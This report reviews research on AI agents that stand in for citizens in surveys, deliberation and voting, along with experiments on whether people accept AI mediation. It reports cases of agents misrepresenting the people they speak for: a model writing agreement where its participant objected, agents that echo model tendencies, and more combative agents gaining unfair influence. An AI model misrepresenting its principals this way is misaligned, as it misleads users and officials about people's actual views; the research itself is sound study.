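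A public made up of these agents would still look more uniform and more partisan than the real one. The spread of their answers was 87 percent of the real spread, up from 70 percent for agents built from demographic facts. The average correlation between attitudes and ideology was 0.26 among real people, 0.38 among the combined agents and 0.57 among the demographic ones. The interviews also did not improve predictions in games played for real money, where the agents did no better than guessing the average choice. Since a vote can have real consequences for the voter, good predictions of survey answers may not carry over to voting.

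Helm, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress*, used legislators' posts on X to predict their votes with an average accuracy of 87 percent. But legislators usually vote with their party and make years of public statements, while most citizens have left no comparable record of their views on an issue such as road pricing.

Joining a discussion is harder to simulate than answering a survey. In *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025) trained models to criticize draft group statements, one of the things participants do with the Habermas Machine. The data came from 2,290 people. For each person, a model read their opinion and the draft, then wrote the critique they might have written.

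Jarrett and colleagues argue that a good representative leads to an outcome equivalent to the one the person would have produced, even if it doesn't copy their words. To measure a stand-in's error, they compare how much participants would value the outcome with and without the stand-in, and take the largest difference across a chosen set of decision procedures. In their experiment, replacing people's critiques with those of trained models caused little or no loss of predicted approval, but using untrained models caused a significant loss.

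Software predicted approval of the new statements, since no participants judged them. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, so a bad stand-in for one person could have little effect on the result. One participant worried that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people away. In that participant's place, the smaller trained model wrote that it agreed with the draft and thought it "captures the nuances of the issue well", while the larger model kept the objection. The smaller model could still pass a test based on outcomes, because one dissenter rarely changes the outcome. Jarrett and colleagues say they built the models for simulation and do not advocate using them in place of accountable people.

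### How 85 percent accuracy can reverse a vote

Suppose the city holds a yes-or-no vote on the car charge using stand-ins for 1,000 residents. If the residents voted themselves, 550 would vote yes and 450 no. The stand-ins are 85 percent accurate in the ordinary sense, so they get 150 votes wrong. The result depends on whose votes those are:

| Yes votes recorded as no | No votes recorded as yes | Recorded result |
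|---|---|---|
| 82 | 68 | 536 yes, 464 no |
| 100 | 50 | 500 yes, 500 no |
| 120 | 30 | 460 yes, 540 no |
| 150 | 0 | 400 yes, 600 no |

When the errors affect both sides at about the same rate, as in the first row, the charge keeps a majority, but a smaller one. Once more than two-thirds of the errors turn a yes into a no, the charge loses. With 120 errors in that direction and 30 in the other, the stand-ins are 78 percent accurate for supporters and 93 percent accurate for opponents, yet a company could truthfully advertise their overall accuracy as 85 percent.

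A difference in accuracy of just over seven points between the two sides is enough to reverse this vote. If overall accuracy is 73 percent, about what Park and colleagues achieved with interviews and surveys, five points is enough. Adding more stand-ins with the same lean would not help, because the percentages would stay the same. The city could detect the lean by polling a random sample of residents on how they would vote, but that poll might settle the question without the stand-ins.

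### Agents that people instruct and correct

*Habermolt* is a public website where people can correct the agents that represent them. Each agent interviews its user, keeps notes on their views, and uses the notes to write opinions and rank group statements in online discussions, often while the user is away. Users can edit everything their agent produces, and they receive a weekly email about an action that may have misrepresented them. By May 2026, the site had 159 agents and 2,404 opinions.

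The developers did not compare the agents' opinions with what users would have written themselves, so *Habermolt* gives no accuracy figure, overall or for any subgroup. Opinions in the same discussion had an average similarity of 0.745 when agents wrote them from their notes, compared with 0.649 when agents first interviewed the user about the topic. In one discussion, 36 of 54 opinions began with the words "Technical safety governance is". Agents with longer notes did not write more distinctive opinions.

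This suggests that the model's tendencies sometimes replaced the user's views. The evidence is limited because only 33 opinions came from interviews on the topic, and similar wording can raise the scores even when opinions differ. But the finding fits the results for personas, which were also too similar.

Letting users correct their agents should make this design more accountable, but only 8 of the 91 users whose agents had submitted opinions through the site ever revised an opinion. Some of the others may have been satisfied, but the site has no way to distinguish them from users who never looked. When users correct an agent's notes, the change affects its future opinions but does not fix similar mistakes in earlier discussions. The software also places each new statement in the middle of every existing agent's ranking until that agent updates the ranking. The winning statement can therefore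 depend on preferences that neither the users nor their agents have expressed.

### Simulated assemblies

Some developers want stand-ins to deliberate with each other as well as answer questions. *Can LLMs deliberate?*, a 2026 paper, tests this with DelibSim, a benchmark in which five agents discuss a topic from a real citizens' assembly. The benchmark covers 1,980 discussions, 12 topics and 11 model configurations. On an automated measure of discussion quality, the agents scored 2.94 and people 2.98, a difference that could be due to chance.

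The agents' opinions varied much less than people's. The average distance between participants' questionnaire answers was 6.5 for the agents and 18.8 for people. Discussion brought people closer together but moved the agents further apart. The agents had less room to converge because they began with such similar views, but this does not explain why they diverged.

Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, explains the benchmark's other main measure, the Deliberative Reason Index. It tests whether people who agree about the reasons also agree about the policies, and whether those who disagree about one disagree about the other. For each pair of participants, researchers calculate the correlation between their ratings of various reasons (*r*) and between their rankings of policies (*p*):

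DRI = 1 − 2 × the average of |*r* − *p*| across all pairs

The score compares how closely two people agree on reasons with how closely they agree on policies. If Ana and Ben's views have a correlation of 0.8 on reasons and 0.7 on policies, their score is 0.8. If the correlation on policies is only 0.2, their score is −0.2. Because the score measures this match, a group can score well without agreeing on what to do. Instructing the agents to follow the norms of good deliberation raised the score by only 0.029, and the effect was negative on ethically complex topics. Giving the agents personas to make their views more diverse did not restore the human pattern either.

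Jang and colleagues compared AI agents with participants in a 2017 South Korean deliberative poll on whether to resume building two nuclear reactors. They created 498 agents from the age, sex, province, occupation and party recorded for real respondents to the poll's first survey. Among panel members who chose a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0 percent at the start and 59.2 percent at the end. The agents' initial support ranged from 29 to 89 percent, depending on the model. After the discussions, all six models produced a majority for stopping construction, the opposite of the real result.

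The agents' discussion with each other had little to do with this. When each agent could see only its own earlier statements, final support stayed within nine points of the result with discussion. The researchers also gave agents an argument against their current position and varied its supposed source. In every model, fewer agents changed sides when the argument was attributed to another participant than when it had no named source. When the prompt presented the argument as the agent's own earlier statement, 81 to 93 percent changed sides.

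The simulation was simpler than the real event, in which people spent three days with experts and moderators. It also used only five facts about each person, so agents based on long interviews might do better. Telling each agent its respondent's real first answer brought the final result closer to the panel's. This was mostly because the agents kept to the side they had been told to take, so a city that already had everyone's answers would learn little from the simulation.

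### A refugee avatar and a candidate for Parliament

Two public experiments outside the laboratory show how such agents can be presented as speaking for people. UNU-CPR, the policy research centre of the United Nations University, created "Ask Amina", an avatar that simulates a refugee in the Metche camp in Chad, and "Ask Abdalla", which represents a fighter in Sudan's Rapid Support Forces. The centre suggested that such avatars might help humanitarian organizations collect data, train staff and understand what communities need, but said it was not proposing them as ready solutions. *Does the United Nations need agents?* (Albrecht, 2025), the working paper on the project, also presents it as a test.

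Amina, an AI refugee avatar, told a 404 Media reporter, "I fled my hometown of Al Junaynah in Sudan back in June 2023". A summary of TechCrunch's *A United Nations research institute created an AI refugee avatar* reports that attendees objected that refugees should speak for themselves.

This objection is stronger for some uses than for others. An aid worker can practice interviewing with Amina without treating her answers as evidence about real refugees. But an organization that asks Amina what the camp needs has to treat her answer as evidence, when it is a model's guess presented as personal testimony and the people in the camp could have answered the question themselves.

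In the 2024 UK general election, the businessman Steve Endacott stood in Brighton Pavilion as "AI Steve". Under the plan described in ITV News' *'AI Steve' stands as MP candidate for Brighton Pavilion* (2024), the AI would talk to constituents at any hour and create policies, and Endacott would attend Parliament to put them into effect. According to NDTV, the system could handle up to 10,000 conversations at once. AI Steve came last with 179 of 52,363 valid votes, or 0.3 percent, according to the official result in UK Parliament's *Election for the constituency of Brighton Pavilion on 4 July 2024*.

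AI Steve had a better claim to speak for people than Amina, because voters could accept or reject the arrangement, and a person, Endacott, would have held the seat and could have lost it. But Euronews (2024) reports that Endacott chaired Neural Voice, the company that supplied the AI. Constituents would have depended on his company's software to pass their views to him, with no obvious way to check that it did so accurately.

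The poor result is weak evidence about whether such a system could work, since unknown independent candidates often get few votes. Support for a similar candidate in Japan did fall once the novelty had passed. Gudiño-Rosero notes that an "AI mayor" in Tama City received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Both candidates offered one AI for everybody, whereas supporters of delegated voting want to give each citizen a separate agent.

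### The argument over delegated voting

In *One Person, One Bot*, Lavi (2025) proposes that every citizen have an agent that votes on every law. Its owner would decide how much freedom to give it and could step in on any issue. Lavi mainly argues that citizens cannot read and vote on all the legislation that affects them, so they elect politicians every few years to do it for them. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Be Your Personal Political Proxy* (2025), an excerpt from the book *Rewiring Democracy*, adds that politicians learn very little from elections about what each voter wants. An agent could vote when it was confident of its owner's view and otherwise ask.

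Unequal participation can also misrepresent public opinion. AI Frontiers points out that poorer citizens often vote less, and in the car charge consultation unequal participation made 40 percent support look like 70 percent. Suppose the city had a stand-in for every adult, each 73 percent accurate and equally likely to be wrong about supporters and opponents. The stand-ins would report 45 percent support, which is much closer to the true figure and correctly shows a majority against the charge.

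A random poll of 1,000 residents would usually come within about three percentage points of the true figure. Park and colleagues paid each participant $60 for the interview and first round of surveys and experiments, so doing the same for a million adults would cost $60 million. That cost might be justified if the city consulted the stand-ins on hundreds of questions. The Brazilian results suggest that even if stand-ins removed unequal turnout, they could be less accurate for some groups than for others, and people whose agents gave the wrong answers would still appear to have taken part.

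Under Lavi's proposal, citizens would authorize their own agents, much as voters authorize politicians to decide on laws not yet drafted. This partly answers the objection that a prediction is not consent. But voters can learn what a politician does from opponents and journalists, whereas only Ana has a reason to watch how her agent votes. If she behaves like most *Habermolt* users, she will rarely correct it.

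A profile also records what someone thought when they last updated it. If Ana supports the car charge and then learns from the engineer that trucks will use an unsafe bridge, she may change her mind. Her agent could read the engineer's calculations, but it would have to predict how they would affect her. The surveys and interviews in Park and colleagues' study did not test this kind of prediction, and the agents in the South Korean simulation did poorly at it. AI Frontiers accepts that people form political preferences through education, discussion and debate, so an agent cannot simply discover them. In *Deliberative Muscles & AI*, Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues (2026) ask how technology can strengthen people's ability to deliberate. They contrast tools that make complicated evidence easier to use with AI that weighs competing views on citizens' behalf.

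An agent that can predict a citizen's vote also threatens the secrecy of the ballot, because anyone with access to the agent can ask how that citizen would vote. Lavi replies that banks and armies protect sensitive data, and that people have become less concerned about political privacy. Neither reply would reassure a worker whose employer opposes her views. Lavi says the most pressing concern about the proposal is that the leaders who set up the system would have to give up much of their own power.

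In a more cautious version, the agent would research a proposal and draft a vote, which would count only if the citizen confirmed it. Officials could publish the unconfirmed predictions separately, as estimates. This would restore consent and give Ana a chance to reconsider, and confirming a vote would take less time than researching it. But it would also bring back some of the unequal participation that stand-ins were meant to fix, because the people with the least time would probably confirm the fewest votes.

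## Survey experiments on whether people accept AI mediation

Suppose a transport ministry announces that an AI system will summarize public comments on a proposed car charge before it invites those comments. Some residents might decide not to write in, and some opponents of the charge might reject any decision that relied on the summary. Researchers have tested similar reactions in surveys and experiments. Their results concern perceived legitimacy, so they show what people accept but can't establish whether it deserves acceptance.

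### When people only read about the AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2025) reports a survey of 1,850 people chosen to resemble Germany's adult population. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a public discussion, such as selecting participants, summarizing contributions or checking facts. The researchers randomly assigned three of the tasks to AI and three to humans. After each description, respondents rated on seven-point scales how interested they would be in taking part and how good the discussion would be, including whether it would be fair and let people like them be heard.

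When AI did the task, interest fell by 0.30 points and the quality rating by 0.29, a drop that Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call the AI penalty. The descriptions were favorable whether AI or humans did the task, so respondents were not reacting to reports of mistakes.

Respondents preferred humans for many of the tasks that governments most often give to AI, such as summarizing contributions and combining opinions. They rated AI and human fact-checkers about the same, although Jungherr and Rauchfleisch think AI is less suited to checking facts than to summarizing.

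The penalty depended heavily on what people already thought of AI. The results imply that interest drops by about 0.56 points for someone who rated AI's risks two points above average, but by only 0.04 points for someone who rated them two points below average. A consultation that advertises its use of AI could therefore lose the people who worry about AI most. This is most likely when the consultation is about AI, as Canada's was.

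Stated interest is only a rough guide to who would actually take part. Income and education made no significant difference to it, contrary to theories of political participation. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that time and money matter more when people have to spend them.

People may object less when officials keep the final say. In *With AI through the energy crisis*, Lünich, Roth and Starke (2026) had 1,205 Germans each read about one of two ways to choose sites for wind turbines. In one version, a citizens' council preselected the sites. In the other, an AI system proposed them using technical data and data on the local population and its acceptance of wind power. In both versions, a regional authority made the final decision.

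On a five-point scale, respondents rated the citizens' council 0.23 points higher than the AI version for giving people like them a say. Ratings of whether the process was fair, satisfactory and appropriate differed by 0.01 points, and expected results and acceptance of the decision did not differ significantly. Half the respondents also read a statement presenting energy supply as a matter of national security, which did not make them more favorable to the AI version.

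The lower score for having a say reflects a real loss, because residents can speak at a council but not through data about them. Lünich and colleagues acknowledge that the experiment compares two whole procedures and does not isolate the effect of AI. More surprisingly, replacing the council did not make the process seem less fair. Respondents may not have noticed much difference between the two versions. When asked how large a part technology played, they gave the AI version 3.6 out of 5 and the council version 3.2. They answered in summer 2022, before ChatGPT was released, so their views may be out of date.

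An earlier German experiment, summarized in *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), also found that people objected less to AI that supported human decision-makers, but consistently considered decisions made by AI alone illegitimate.

### When people have tried it

Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, asked 746 people in the United States to try three ways of dividing a budget among AI safety priorities. They then rated their satisfaction with each from 1 to 10:

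| Process | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|
| The participant joins a discussion with four AI agents | 7.6 |
| An AI agent interviews the participant, then speaks for them in a discussion with other agents | 6.9 |
| One AI system interviews the participant and writes the budget alone | 6.1 |

People preferred to speak for themselves, but they rated the first two processes about equally on procedural justice, which includes whether a process is ethical and lets people express their views. Most people who tried an AI representative thought it had represented them accurately. However, none of the processes involved other people. Participants split evenly when asked to compare an AI representative with a discussion among humans.

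The study's abstract reports that AI representatives recovered 68 percent of the difference in satisfaction between the single AI system and direct discussion. That figure matches a satisfaction questionnaire, but the figure from the direct comparison of the three processes is 58 percent.

Ratings of fairness can also fail to reflect unequal influence. In 5,947 discussions between agents representing simulated people, Anthis and colleagues found that an agent had more influence on the budget if it was instructed to write longer messages or cooperate less. Agents using Claude Opus 5 also had more influence than those using the four other models. In the study with real people, participants with less cooperative agents were more favorable to being represented. A company that designed agents to satisfy their users might therefore make the agents more combative, which would put users of milder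 agents at a disadvantage. Participants were aware of some of this danger, since 80 percent were moderately or extremely worried about manipulation.

People can also be satisfied with an agent that represents them poorly. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) worked with 12 people in the UK to build agents that would express their preferences about home energy. Each participant corrected a description of themselves and tested their agent, and most came to think it represented them well. Participants and their agents then separately answered questions about five situations, such as when to charge an electric car. Their answers matched only some of the time, and the agents were more decisive and more like each other than the people were.

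Fell argues that helping to build an agent can act as an "overtrust engine", increasing confidence while hiding errors. The study had only 12 participants and no comparison group, so it cannot show that taking part caused the trust, though it does show that a user's approval does not establish that an agent is accurate. The same caution applies to the participants in the larger study who said their agents had represented them well.

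### Why the findings seem to conflict

The Germans who read about AI mediation were less willing to take part, yet participants in the Habermas Machine experiments preferred its statements to those of human mediators 56 percent of the time. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch suggest that experience may make people more supportive. This is plausible, but none of these studies measured the same people's willingness to take part before and after they used an AI mediator.

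Part of the conflict arises because the studies measured different things. The Germans considered whether to join a discussion, while participants in the Habermas Machine study had already joined one and were choosing between texts. A resident could dislike AI running a consultation and still prefer its draft to a volunteer's clumsy one. The drop in interest (about 0.15 standard deviations) and the preference for the machine's statements were also both modest.

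People who strongly dislike AI may be less likely to sign up for experiments with it, which would make participants' ratings higher than the general public's. Experience does not seem to erase such attitudes. In the study by Anthis and colleagues, people who already viewed AI favorably were more satisfied with all three processes after trying them.

Experiments with labels suggest another explanation, which is that people can think less of a text because AI wrote it and still be influenced by it. *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (2025) found that, in a representative sample of UK adults, the label made content seem less accurate but had limited effects beyond that. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects* (2025), people read policy arguments attributed to AI, to a human expert or to nobody. The AI label did not make the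 arguments less persuasive, although its wording, "expert AI model", may have helped.

For the ministry, the German survey is the better guide to who might stay away, while the experiments with users better indicate how participants would react to a draft. Researchers could connect the two by inviting a random sample of residents to a real discussion, telling half that AI will mediate it, and recording who turns up. They could then ask all attendees whether they would return.

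### Accepting a decision after losing

*AI and Collective Decisions* examined the hardest test of a consultation, whether the losing side accepts the result. In the study, 181 people in the United States voted on three proposals, including a minimum wage of $30 an hour. The researchers told every participant that the decision had gone against them.

About half the participants first saw a display of other people's predicted support for each proposal. They could click on a person to read about their life and hear recorded excerpts of them describing relevant experiences. A language model had predicted each person's support from an interview and selected the excerpts. The other participants saw only the result and a brief justification.

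An AI system had also interviewed about half of each group for 45 minutes. Among the rest, the display raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision was made by 0.77. Willingness to abide by the decision rose by 0.34, but this fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

The display raised trust much less among people who had been interviewed, by about 0.18 standard deviations. The interview made people feel more heard but did not significantly increase their trust. The researchers suggest that interviewees felt more invested and so took losing harder. If that is right, asking people for more detailed input could make them less forgiving when a decision goes against them.

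The results shown to participants were not real. To make each loss believable, the researchers chose a set of profiles in which most people appeared to disagree with the participant. For example, someone who supported the higher minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it. The recordings in the display were genuine, and at least one participant who suspected that the percentages were fake was reassured by hearing their own.

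The researchers fixed the result in advance, which was a legitimate way to study losing, but the display therefore increased trust in a predetermined result. A government could use real voices to make a misleading selection of opinions convincing. The experiment also cannot show whether AI was necessary, because it did not include a display made by hand.

Germann, Marien and Muradova (2022), in *Scaling Up*, studied losing without any AI. They asked 1,309 Irish adults whether they supported a universal basic income of €200 a week, then described an imaginary decision that went against each person's preference. Some versions included a citizens' assembly that made a recommendation. Either parliament or a referendum then settled the matter. Respondents rated the process on scales from 0 to 10:

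| Feature of the process | Change in perceived fairness | Change in acceptance |
|---|---|---|
| An assembly made a recommendation, and the final decision followed it | +0.96 | +0.58 |
| An assembly made a recommendation, and the final decision went against it | +0.45 | +0.14 (not significant) |
| Voters decided by referendum instead of parliament | +1.49 | +1.17 |

The first two rows compare each process with one that had no assembly. An assembly increased acceptance only when the final decision followed its recommendation. Germann and colleagues conclude that the benefits of assemblies largely depend on governments following their recommendations.

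People may have accepted defeat more readily because they learned that a group of ordinary citizens disagreed with them, and not because officials followed the assembly's recommendation. The experiment cannot separate these explanations because every respondent lost. The assembly had therefore rejected the respondent's position whenever officials followed its recommendation, and had taken the respondent's side whenever they overruled it.

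If the second explanation is right, opponents of the car charge might accept it more readily after hearing that the public wants it. A false claim of public support could have the same effect if they couldn't check it.

The experiment also suggests that governments may face little backlash for ignoring an assembly's advice. Even when the final decision went against the assembly, people rated the process as somewhat fairer than one without an assembly. But respondents read about a single imaginary decision, and a government that repeatedly ignored its assemblies might get a worse reaction. Most of the benefit of involving an assembly came from people with little trust in politicians, and repeated disappointments might affect them most.

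The effect sizes suggest that how a decision is made can matter as much as whether AI is involved. In the German survey of public discussions, AI lowered quality ratings by about 0.22 standard deviations. An assembly whose recommendation prevailed raised perceived fairness by 0.37 standard deviations, and a referendum raised it by 0.57. The comparison is rough because the studies took place in different countries and asked different questions.

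### Polls about chatbots and politicians

Some polls seem to show that people would welcome AI in politics. The Collective Intelligence Project, a research organization, regularly surveys about 1,000 people from many countries through online discussions on Remesh. It asked how far they trust AI chatbots "to act in their best interests", according to its *A global snapshot of trust and AI*. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* reports that 58 percent trusted their chatbot to do so, compared with 28 percent for elected officials.

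The organization's later report for 2025, *How the World Lives with AI*, states that 58 percent of people trust chatbots *more than* elected representatives. This does not follow from the earlier figures. If everyone who trusted elected officials also trusted their chatbot, only 30 percent would trust the chatbot alone. That share would reach 58 percent only if nobody trusted both.

Neither version shows that people want a chatbot to represent them. Someone may trust a chatbot because it gives useful advice about a lease or an illness without trusting it to tell a minister what the city thinks. On a separate, more political question, about 37 percent of respondents agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than government representatives. Support was lower in a 2023 German survey cited by Lünich and colleagues, in which only about 15 percent favored using AI in political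 decisions.

The same report found that 55 percent of people trusted AI chatbots but only about 34 percent trusted the companies that make them. A ministry that buys a summarizer depends on such a company, so people who trust chatbots may not trust the whole arrangement.

Trust depends partly on how a government describes its use of AI. *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) found that people trusted government more when they read about the benefits of AI in routine tasks than when they read about human officials doing the work. But using AI this way can also make people feel less in control, according to the paper. A ministry might gain trust by announcing how many hours its AI summarizer saves, even if the summaries are poor.

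### Whether readers defer to "the public's view"

The minister in the car charge example gave the summary authority by presenting it as what the public wants. No published experiment appears to have tested the effect of doing this by giving officials or other readers the same text under different labels, such as "summary of 5,000 comments" and "the public's view". It is therefore unknown how much the second label would change their decisions, or whether it would make them check the comments less carefully.

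Research on automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated output, suggests that people may not correct errors in AI summaries. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed suggestions labeled as coming from AI. They were less likely to correct mistakes when doing so took extra effort or when they viewed AI favorably. Checking a summary against 5,000 comments takes a lot of effort. But officials may have to defend their decisions, and according to the report, accountability can affect how strong the bias is.

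AI summaries can also change readers' opinions. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) found that summaries stressing the benefits or harms of something were more persuasive to people who trusted AI more. Those summaries described an issue, however, and did not claim to report public opinion on it.

Other evidence suggests that officials may ignore the public instead of deferring to it. *Lost in Translation* compared AI consultations in three countries and found that policymakers did not appear responsive to the comments they received. Officials might do both, citing a summary as the public's voice when it supports their plans and dismissing it as the views of a few thousand volunteers when it does not.

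An experiment could test for this by asking officials to write a recommendation on the car charge. Each would receive the same six-sentence summary under one of three labels: "AI summary of 5,000 comments", "summary of 5,000 comments" or "what the public wants". The comments would be one click away. After the officials made their recommendations, the researchers would show them a representative poll with the opposite result and let them revise. Before the experiment, the researchers would record each official's opinion of the charge, to see whether officials defer mainly to summaries they agree with.

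The researchers could measure how many officials opened the comments, changed their recommendation after seeing the poll, or wrote "the public" where the summary said "respondents". Suppose half the officials who saw the plain summary never opened the comments, and the label "what the public wants" raised that share to 60 percent. The researchers would need about 385 officials for each label, or 1,155 in total, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Recruiting that many would be difficult, but a government that already trains staff to use a summarizer could include the experiment in the training.
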